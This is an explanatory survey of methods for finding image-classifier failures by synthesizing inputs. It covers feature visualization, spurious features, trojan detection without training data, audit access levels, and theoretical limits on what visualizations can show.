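# Finding model failures by synthesizing inputs without access to training data

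## Why build test inputs from scratch, and what "without training data" means

Developers usually test a machine-learning model by running it on examples that people have collected and labeled, then counting the mistakes. A tester can also construct examples with a search procedure that starts from noise or arbitrary text and keeps changing it until the model responds strongly or wrongly. The result is called a synthesized input. For more than a decade, researchers have used synthesized inputs to see what image classifiers have learned, and they have since used them to look for deliberately planted faults. Much of the interest is practical, because people who download or audit a model often don't get its training data.

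An early example came from Google in June 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) searched for an image that a photo-labeling network would label "banana". They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the banana score. This did not work very well until they also required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. A built-in assumption like this about what inputs look like is called a *prior*. The same search for "dumbbell" produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Google later released the code as DeepDream, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recount in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

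The arms were evidence that arm pixels helped raise this network's score for "dumbbell". Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the cause was perhaps that the network had never been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report checking the training photographs or testing whether the network would miss a dumbbell lying on a gym floor.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

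A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A color image 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers (10 to 30 in the networks of 2015), each made up of units. A unit takes numbers from the layer below and computes a single number, its activation, which measures how strongly it responds to the image. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and units near the end to things as complex as whole buildings or trees.

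The final step is a weighted sum. Write φ(x)ⱼ for the activation of unit j in the next-to-last layer when the input is image x. The score for class k is then

f_k(x) = Σⱼ w_kj · φ(x)ⱼ + b_k

where training has fixed the weights w_kj and the constant b_k. This raw score is the logit of class k. ResNet-50, a network that turns up in many of these experiments, has 2,048 units in its next-to-last layer. ImageNet, the photo collection behind most of them, has 1,000 classes, so every image produces 1,000 logits. The class with the largest logit is the answer, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

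A gradient is a list of sensitivities. It gives, for each number one could adjust, how much a chosen output would rise if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights until the network labels its examples correctly. Synthesis holds the weights still and adjusts the image:

x ← x + η · ∇ₓ f_k(x)

Here ∇ₓ f_k(x) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels and η is a small step size. A few hundred repetitions are often enough.

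### How spurious features arise and why test sets miss them

Under this procedure, a network can learn any rule that gets the training labels right, not just the one its developers had in mind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the location. The network learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

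Real cases follow the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognize cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that worked on scans from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

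Grass, the corner of the picture and the metal token are spurious features, cues that predicted the label in training but are not part of what the label means. A person has to decide what a label means, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) state in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that judging a signal to be spurious takes domain expertise. Studying the data alone also cannot show which spurious features a model uses. *UNMASK* (2026) explains, for text classifiers, that a dataset may contain many accidental correlations and the trained model may use only some of them.

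Developers usually split one collection at random, train on one part and test on the other. The stars sit in their corners in both parts, so a model can score high using either the shape rule or the location rule. Geirhos and colleagues say that no test on data from the same source can distinguish such rules. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about evaluation in general, that two models can behave identically while one of them relies on a brittle heuristic.

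*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives a natural example from ImageNet. About 15% of the training photographs labeled "hummingbird" contain a bird feeder, and another 15% contain part of one. The researchers collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four different ImageNet classifiers labeled these "hummingbird". Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test set also lacks photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. Models pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, which has a class for bird feeders, depended less on such cues but still depended on them.

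A failure is an input on which the model gives a wrong output, whatever the reason. A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone plants in a model so that a specific feature, the trigger, causes a wrong output they chose. The trigger can be as simple as a small white square in an image. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a test set can expose the trojan only if some of its inputs contain the trigger.

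### Searching a dataset and synthesizing an input

Many debugging tools begin with a dataset. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels in an image that contributed most to the model's answer. This can work when the user already suspects a problem. Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images they had contaminated with a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, and kept the models that demonstrably used the added signal. The saliency methods marked the tag in images that contained it, but gave no useful sign of the defect on images without it.

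The same researchers then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a model for deployment, on a scale of 1 to 5. The median rating for a defective model was 4 with no explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of three kinds of explanation. When the researchers told participants about the possible spurious signals in advance, the median fell to 2 for one of the three methods, which measures dependence on concepts the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanation methods in the same setting, where the user doesn't know the signal, and concludes more favorably that some of them may be effective.

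A second family of tools searches a labeled dataset for error slices, which are groups of images with a high error rate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) formally defines the task as finding coherent groups in a validation set on which a fixed model's average error exceeds its overall average by some margin ε. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model to propose attributes such as color, pose and background, tags every image with them, and enumerates combinations. On five bear classes from ImageNet, it found 1,086 three-attribute slices on which a ResNet-18 scored at least 0.2 below its overall accuracy. One slice was white teddy bears not holding anything, which the model confused with polar bears.

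This is a lot of useful information for a tester with a good dataset, but it has two gaps. First, a slice shows up only if the model makes mistakes in it. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) points out that a model may classify every image correctly because of a spurious background, and then a search through its errors finds nothing.

The other gap is coverage. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that a tool that analyzes behavior on a dataset can characterize the model only on features in that dataset. If nobody collected a photograph of an empty bird feeder, saliency maps and slices can't show how the model handles one. Even when Casper and colleagues planted trojans and supplied images containing the triggers, most of 16 saliency tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that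 a validation set may not capture all error types. They try to predict unseen slices by swapping tags or by asking a language model for hard cases, and accuracy on the predicted slices for image classification was 7.6% and 18.4% lower. These methods go beyond the dataset, but only to combinations of attributes that a person or a language model has already named.

Synthesis drops this requirement because the search follows whatever increases the model's response, so no one has to think of arms beforehand. But a camera would not produce the synthesized images, and the model may never respond as strongly to the inputs it receives in use. Some researchers therefore combine the approaches. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from questions that large vision-language models answer wrongly, proposes a spurious cue for each error, and checks the proposal with generated pictures. Checking 194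 candidate cases took 3,880 images and about $310.

### Two scales: data and access

Building inputs from scratch is one thing and doing without training data is another. Neuhaus and colleagues synthesized an image of a bird feeder starting from plain gray, with no hummingbird in the result. But they had first computed which combination of units to maximize from the training photographs of hummingbirds. Authors use "data-free" for quite different situations, so it helps to ask what each method still needs. From most to least:

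- The training data itself, as in the method of Neuhaus and colleagues.
- Other data from the same domain. *CLEANN* (2020), a defense against trojans, assumes the weights and a small set of clean, unlabeled images. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) has a "data-limited" version that gets by on one image per class.
- A pretrained generator, meaning a network that produces realistic images after training on some other collection. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) has "data-free" in its title and relies on a pretrained diffusion model.
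- Preprocessing statistics, such as the average and spread of pixel values that the developer used to rescale images. These are only a few numbers, but a tester without them may feed the model images on the wrong scale.
- No data at all. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, use "data-free" in this strict sense: no training samples, no test samples and no lookalike samples.

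Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations using averages and variances recorded during training. Anyone who has the weights of such a network therefore has a summary of its training data, even without the data itself. *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) uses this summary to train an image generator until its pictures reproduce the recorded statistics.

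That advantage disappears for someone who can only send the model inputs, so access needs its own scale. White-box access is the highest level and includes the weights, activations and gradients. Query access is lower and only lets someone submit inputs and see outputs. *MIBench* (2024) separates interfaces that return a probability for every class from those that return only the winning label. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) explains that a search can still rank its candidates using probabilities. With labels alone, an attacker must estimate a gradient from many queries, or train substitute models on the answers and work on those.

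The two scales are independent. *FreeEagle* (2023), a trojan detector, needs no clean or poisoned images but needs full white-box access. The method of Yu and colleagues uses neither gradients nor weights, but it still needs access to the network's internals, because it sends random numbers straight into the final block and checks whether the network predicts one class suspiciously often. An outsider could not run it through a public interface that only accepts pictures and returns answers.

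The literature on auditing often merges the two scales, and papers disagree about whether white-box access includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically excludes it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access by weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, and puts information about how developers built the system into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This last usage is the clearest, because an auditor can have the weights without the data, or a sample of the data without the weights.

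### Response, reliance and failure

The dumbbell images show that arms raise the score, but not whether the network needs them. Responding to context can also be harmless, since people use context too.

The claim that a model relies on the wrong features is stronger, and supporting it requires an intervention. Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to judge the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. The workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 units responded to something outside the object. Singla and Feizi then added noise to the image regions that drive such units and measured the drop in accuracy. For the class "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the bird itself cut it by less than 5%. The model was relying on features outside the bird, even though every photograph in the experiment showed a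 drake.

A failure is an input that the model gets wrong, like the empty feeder labeled "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues chose their photographs partly because they were misclassified, so the photographs show that such failures exist but not how common they are. Failures also happen without a spurious feature. Chen and colleagues found that the worst slices for four object detectors overlapped by 86% on average, which they attribute to objects that are simply hard to detect. For three image classifiers, the overlap was 31%, and they suspect the training data is the cause.

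Counts of "spurious features" depend heavily on which of these claims an author means. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues strong enough to trigger the class without the object, and required the synthesized image to show mainly the cue. They found 322 such cues in 233 ImageNet classes. An earlier search of ImageNet, which accepted any spurious cue and used a different model, reported 630 cues in 357 classes.

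## Feature visualization: finding the input a model responds to most

The search that put arms on the dumbbells belongs to a family of methods called activation maximization. The tester picks a unit or a logit and looks for the input that makes it as large as possible. Feature visualization is the same search with constraints added so that people can read the resulting image. The problem in its general form is

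x* = argmaxₓ [ h(x) − λ · R(x) ]

Here h(x) is the activation or logit under study, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Most research since 2009 has been about R, because maximizing h alone produces unreadable images. R also limits which faults the search can reveal.

### One run of the search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. Instead of a penalty they fixed the image's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A run goes like this:

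1. Fill the image with random values.
2. Run it through the network and read off h(x). This is the forward pass.
3. Work backward through the network to get the gradient of h(x) with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises h(x).
5. Rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when h(x) no longer rises by much.

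Erhan and colleagues ran this search from nine random starting inputs for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starting inputs led to roughly the same pattern.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the search to a classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty, R(x) = ‖x‖², so the update became

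x ← x + η · (∇h(x) − λ · ∇R(x))

The early version of the method started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result, so even it used a little information from the training data. Over the next few years, researchers added remedies such as smoothness penalties, blurring and small random shifts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined the main ones in *Feature Visualization* (2017), and later papers use their recipe, which takes 2,560 steps per image, as the standard baseline. All of these versions need gradients, and therefore white-box access.

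### Why the unconstrained search ends in noise

Without the regularization term R, the search usually produces an image that looks like television static. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) includes an image that a network classifies as "bell pepper" although no person could see a pepper in it.

Static can raise a logit sharply, largely because the small effects of many pixel changes add up. For small changes, a logit behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by about ε · Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the gradient for value i. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01 and the average |wᵢ| is also 0.01. For an image with 150,528 values, the logit rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15. The change to the image is too small to notice, but a lead of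 15 over each of the other 999 logits gives the class a probability above 99.9%. Each pixel in the static can add to the logit separately, without the coordinated changes to thousands of pixels that a recognizable pepper requires.

The network's design adds to the problem. Olah and colleagues point out that layers that shrink the image leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say nobody fully understands what causes the noise. They relate the noise to adversarial examples, which are ordinary photographs altered so slightly that people see no difference but the model changes its answer. Nguyen and colleagues mention a photograph of a school bus that was labeled "ostrich" after such a change. Static labeled "bell pepper" is also a real failure, but it won't help a tester find the bird feeder.

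### Penalties, shifts and encodings

Every remedy is a prior, an assumption about which images are likely, and Nguyen and colleagues express this as a formula. If p(x) is the probability of coming across image x, the most probable image for a class maximizes log p(class | x) + log p(x). The penalty stands in for −log p(x). Penalizing the squared norm, for example, amounts to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image, so extreme values are unlikely.

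A total-variation penalty adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. It is based on the assumption that natural images are mostly smooth. The penalty removes static but also weakens real edges, and blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Some priors suit only one kind of picture. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes a search on images of cells with a penalty that favors dark backgrounds, which would make little sense for photographs of cows.

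With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little at each step before computing the gradient, so the search maximizes the average response over many slightly different versions. This discourages static, which depends on exact pixel positions and loses much of its effect when it moves. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. This assumes that such small changes should not affect the network's response, so the search would tend to miss a fault that depends on an exact pixel position.

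Changing how the program stores the image also helps. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave (its magnitude) and where its crests fall (its phase). In the 2017 recipe the search adjusts the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z holds the waves, w boosts the broad ones and F⁻¹ turns the result back into pixels. The best image is in principle the same as before, but the search takes a different route and meets less static on the way. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the encoding only speeds up the search or also steers it to different images. They also adjust for the way colors vary together, and they measured this in the training set. A tester without the training set would have to take those few numbers from other photographs.

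A pattern network (short for compositional pattern-producing network) is another way to encode an image. This small network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a color, and the search adjusts the network's weights. Color tends to vary smoothly with position, so the resulting images have clean curves and flat areas, and rarely any static.

### MACO and VITAL borrow more from real images

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. The resulting images had much more energy at high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, than ImageNet photographs do. Images made from older networks did not have this excess.

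Their method, MACO, rules this out. It writes each wave as z = r·e^(iφ), sets every magnitude r to its average over a collection of photographs, and lets the search change only the phases φ. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the search still has plenty of freedom. It no longer needs λ, and the only random transformations it needs are cropping and added noise. The only data MACO requires is a table of average magnitudes, which a tester could compute from any large set of photographs.

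Fel and colleagues made images for 500 ImageNet classes and showed them to six other classifiers. When the images came from one of the vision transformers, these classifiers recognized the intended class in 64% to 96% of MACO images, depending on the classifier, and in 25% to 61% of images made with the 2017 recipe. Removing the cropping and the noise raised the average logit from about 5 to 11.7 but moved the images further from real photographs of the class.

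Fel and colleagues also warn that an informative image, including one that reveals a spurious feature, may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images. For example, a search with fixed average magnitudes could miss the stripe pattern that Adebayo and colleagues used to contaminate their training images, because stripes across a whole image put more energy into a few waves than the fixed magnitudes allow. The constraint can also be too tight when the search starts from a given photograph. When *Feature Accentuation* (2024) kept the photograph's magnitudes, the results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than with the ordinary Fourier encoding.

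*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximization with distribution matching. It collects real photographs of a class, 50 by default, and records the activations they produce in several layers. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have the same distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of values and pairs them by rank. If a channel (a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions) gives 5, 1 and 3 on the new image and 2, 4 and 6 on the references, VITAL pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, then adjusts the image to shrink the differences. Plain maximization rewards an image with twenty fragments of pepper because each fragment raises the logit, but matching penalizes it because real photographs don't produce so many high activations.

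To compare methods, Görgün and colleagues asked CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to name the class in each picture. The pictures came from a ResNet-50, and the right answer was CLIP's first choice for

- 69% of real photographs
- 67% of VITAL images
- 30% of images from DeepInversion, a method that uses the statistics stored in batch-normalization layers
- 13% of MACO images
- 7% of images made with a Fourier encoding.

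*VITAL* uses reference photographs, so it is not data-free and is not presented as such. In the supplement's tests, CLIP still recognized 58% of the synthesized images when the references were five photographs per class, and 62% when they came from the test set. With random photographs that did not match the class, the images lost coherence.

CLIP measures whether a picture looks like the class, but a tester wants to know what the network uses. A picture that matches real photographs may include things that appear in them but have little effect on the logit. The supplement gives the example of "agaric", a kind of mushroom. When the program weighted activations by their contribution to the class, the picture narrowed to the cap and the color of the spores. This picture is harder to recognize than the unweighted one but closer to what the classifier responds to.

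Scores like these also depend heavily on settings. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the MACO images made from one ResNet. Görgün and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 recognized only 29% of its own MACO images at a width of 224 pixels, and 2% at 1,024. The two groups used different versions of ResNet, image sizes and optimizers, so we can't conclude much about MACO in general from either result.

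### One maximum can hide other triggers

Suppose an image has only two properties: a, how clearly it shows the shape of an object, and b, how clearly it shows a typical background. The logit is 2a + 3b, and a² + b² = 1 limits the total, just as Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm. The gradient is (2, 3) everywhere, so the best image lies in that direction:

(a, b) = (2, 3) / √13 ≈ (0.55, 0.83)

The picture shows more background than object, so a tester can see that the network responds to background. The dumbbells with arms are an example.

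The prior can change whether the object or the background dominates the image, even when the network stays the same. Suppose the background is grass, which is full of fine detail, and a smoothness penalty weights it four times as heavily as the object. The search then maximizes 2a + 3b − (a² + 4b²), and the object dominates the best image, with a = 1 and b = 0.375.

Next, suppose either cue is enough for the network and the logit is max(2a, 3b). The best image is (0, 1), with a logit of 3. The object is missing from this image, although the object alone would give a logit of 2. A tester might wrongly conclude that the network ignores shape.

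The opposite case, max(3a, 2b), is worse for an auditor. The search returns a reassuring picture of the object with no background, but the background alone still gives a logit of 2. If every other class scores below 2 on that background, the network will report an object that isn't there. An auditor could miss, for example, that the network labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird".

More random starts solve the problem in the toy example, but may not in real networks. With max(2a, 3b), gradient ascent reaches the object from any start where 2a > 3b, which is about 37% of starts if all angles are equally likely. Ten starts would miss it less than 1% of the time. The tester has to keep every result, though, because keeping only the highest of the ten would discard the object. In real networks, Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge on similar images, as Erhan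 and colleagues had found. A trigger that needs many pixels in a particular arrangement could be reachable from only a tiny share of starts.

A diversity term tackles this directly. The program makes several images at once and subtracts a penalty for their similarity:

maximize Σᵢ h(xᵢ) − μ · (similarity between the images)

Suppose two images are optimized together, using the logit max(2a, 3b) and a penalty of μ times their cosine similarity. Two copies of the background score 3 + 3 − μ, while one background and one object score 3 + 2, so the object appears once μ exceeds 1. If the object alone gave a logit of only 0.5, μ would have to exceed 2.5. The μ needed depends on how weak the hidden cue is, which nobody knows in advance.

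Olah and colleagues give an example of what a diversity term can reveal. A single image synthesized for one unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and color. But they also found that the diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. An alternative is to sort training photographs into clusters and start one search from the average of each cluster. This divides a class more naturally, but it requires the training photographs.

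### Choosing a logit, a unit or a learned direction

The obvious way to find what triggers a class is to maximize its logit. Simonyan and colleagues noticed early that a search that maximizes the class's probability instead can succeed by lowering the other classes' logits, and the images they got this way were poor. Maximizing the logit, however, can also raise the logits of similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image that maximizes the logit for the hartebeest, an antelope. It is likely to raise the logit for the similar-looking impala too, perhaps even more strongly. A tester should therefore check which label the model gives the finished image.

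Maximizing inner units can reveal cues that maximizing a logit hides. If one unit responds to shape and another to background, maximizing each separately shows both cues, even when the logit is max(2a, 3b). Görgün and colleagues visualized the three most important units for each of several classes. For "pineapple", the units responded to groups of fruit. The researchers interpret this as a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs show such groups. A tester could then show the network a bowl of fruit without a pineapple.

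A model has thousands of units, and not all of them have a single meaning. For example, one unit that Olah and colleagues examined responded to cats, foxes and cars. Some researchers therefore maximize a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, instead of a single unit. A popular way to find useful directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

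Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, measured the difference this makes. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the six units that contributed most to the prediction, used MACO to make an image that activated them, and checked whether the classifier gave this image the same label as the photograph. They repeated the experiment with features from a sparse autoencoder instead of units.

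| Classifier | Same label, using units | Same label, using autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels (DINO) | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Vision transformer trained without labels (DINO) | 8% | 89% |

For the transformers, the choice of target decided whether the method worked at all. For the ResNets, the autoencoder made things worse.

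Finding a feature that people can interpret doesn't show how much a network's predictions depend on it. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) found a feature in a ResNet-18 that was active for churches and for petrol pumps shaped like towers. He then edited the network's weights to suppress it. Accuracy fell on petrol pumps but hardly changed on churches, which shows that the network relied on the feature much more for petrol pumps. Flovik identified the feature from real test images, and his autoencoder was also trained on activations from real images. Yamauchi and colleagues trained their autoencoder on part of the classifier's own training set. An auditor without that data would need a substitute collection, and the autoencoder may never learn separate directions for features that are rare in it.

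### Sampling instead of maximizing

Even with good regularization, the input that maximizes a model's response is an extreme case. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity to search for images that excite a brain area that responds to faces. The predicted response to the optimized images was about four times as high as the predicted response to a photograph of a face.

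Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to look for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. They want a distribution q whose average activation is at least some level m and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q and equals zero when the two distributions are the same. The solution is

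q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where β grows with m and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each image keeps its natural frequency, multiplied by a factor that rises with its activation. Ordinary feature visualization is an extreme version of the same idea, with a handmade penalty in place of p and so much weight on the objective that only the single best image is left.

In the toy example, sampling from q recovers the hidden cue, the object. Suppose s = max(2a, 3b) and images of the object alone and of the background alone are equally common. With β = 1, their shares in q are proportional to e² and e³, so 27% of the samples show the object. But q also depends on how common images naturally are, so rare triggers appear less often. If images of the background alone are 100 times rarer than images of the object alone, only 2.6% of the samples show the background, even though it gives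 the higher activation. A tester looking for unusual failures would have to raise β or draw many samples.

Zhou and colleagues draw from q using a diffusion model, a pretrained generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps, and nudge each step toward higher activation. This makes the method slower than MACO, and the images also reflect what the generator has learned. They tested it on 100 random features of DINOv3, a large vision model, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder trained on ImageNet. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a generator through its text prompt, after tuning all the methods to reach similar activations. On one automatic measure of image quality, where higher is better, their method scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On the other, their method scored 6.8, DiffExplainer 6.7 and MACO 4.5.

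Both scores reward images that look good, which favors generators trained on photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favor plausible pictures and miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". Planted triggers are often this kind of evidence. For example, few photographs have a small white square in the corner, so a sampler that stays close to photographs will rarely produce one.

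## Prototype generation and whether made-up images are processed like real ones

Testers usually study feature visualizations to predict what a network will do with photographs. The visualization for "cat" raises the cat logit, but the network may process it differently from photographs of cats. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared how networks process the two kinds of image and found little resemblance through most of the network. After their preprint came out in 2023, two researchers at Leap Labs, an interpretability startup, replied later that year with a new method and reported that its images pass the comparison.

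### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of the same class share features. If a network has units that respond to paws, for example, two photographs of cats should activate some of the same units, and so should a good visualization of "cat". Geirhos and colleagues call an image's pattern of activations from the first layer to the last its path, and they measure how similar two images' paths are in each layer.

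Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the units in a layer by how strongly they respond to each image and checks how well the two rankings agree. The result is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. For n units without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of unit i. Suppose a layer has four units, and one photograph gives activations of 9, 4, 2 and 1 while another gives 30, 5, 8 and 1. The second and third units have swapped places, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Only the order matters, so it makes no difference that the second photograph produced higher numbers.

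The check makes three comparisons in every layer:

- two photographs of the same class, which gives the most similarity one could hope for
- two photographs of different classes, which gives the similarity of unrelated images
- a photograph and a visualization of the same class.

The score then places the visualization between the two baselines:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would.

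Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on InceptionV1, a 2015 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with the standard 2017 method. They used only ten classes because comparing photographs across all 1,000 classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

Through the first two-thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0, meaning that a visualization of a cat had about as much in common with photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza did. The scores rose in the last third, as expected when the search maximizes a logit at the end of the network. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers don't show that the network computed them in the same way. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

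The researchers tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail, using two other collections: ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which has photographs of things that belong to no ImageNet class. In these collections, two photographs of the same class still produced more similar activations than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. Either unfamiliarity isn't the cause, or visualizations differ much more from ordinary photographs than NINCO's pictures do.

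*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that synthesized images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as natural images did. Stopping the synthesis early brought activations down to natural levels, but the resulting images looked no more like photographs and hardly showed meaningful features.

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, so a method that passes may still mislead in some other way. They also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on photographs hardly changes.

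### What the theorems rule out

The check applies to one visualization method and one network. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no method that only finds the inputs that activate a unit most and least can guarantee correct predictions for neural networks in general.

The idea of the proof fits into an image with one pixel. Let its value x run from 0 to 1, and suppose that a perfect search finds the lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and the highest, 1, at x = 1. Many functions fit these facts, including these two:

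- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1.
- f₂ climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there.

At x = 0.5, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 1. Any prediction for this input will be off by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions. A tester could ignore the images, always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations, and never be off by more than 0.5.

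The general theorem has the same form. For every function in a broad family, there is another function in that family with the same visualizations, and any rule for predicting activations from the visualizations will be wrong about at least one of them by half the range or more. A second theorem covers the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and that turns out to be impossible to guarantee too. The answers depend on what the tester already knows about the unit:

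| What the tester already knows | Can visualizations guarantee a good prediction of the activation? | Can they guarantee a correct choice between "nearer the maximum" and "nearer the minimum"? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, even one trained in the standard way | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
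| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| How fast it can change at most | No | Only if that limit is tight |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Both functions in the one-pixel example climb with a slope of 2. If the tester knew that the slope never exceeds 1, this limit on speed would leave only the straight line from 0 to 1, and every prediction would be exact. Nobody has such a tight limit for an ordinary image classifier.

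Even when a unit computes a weighted sum, the images that give its lowest and highest activations may not determine which sum it computes. Suppose a unit takes two pixels, and its activation is lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0). The unit might copy the first pixel, or it might compute one minus the second. For the image (1, 1), the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that this ambiguity depends on the limits on pixel values, and that adding a penalty to the search could remove it. For instance, if the image's norm is fixed, the best image is proportional to the weights, as it was for 2a + 3b.

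These worst-case results prove that misleading cases exist, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces them. People can still learn something from visualizations. In the 2020 experiments on natural and synthesized images, participants who saw visualizations of a unit did better than chance at choosing which of two photographs activated it strongly. The theorems allow for this, but they imply that a person can't know in advance which units people will guess correctly.

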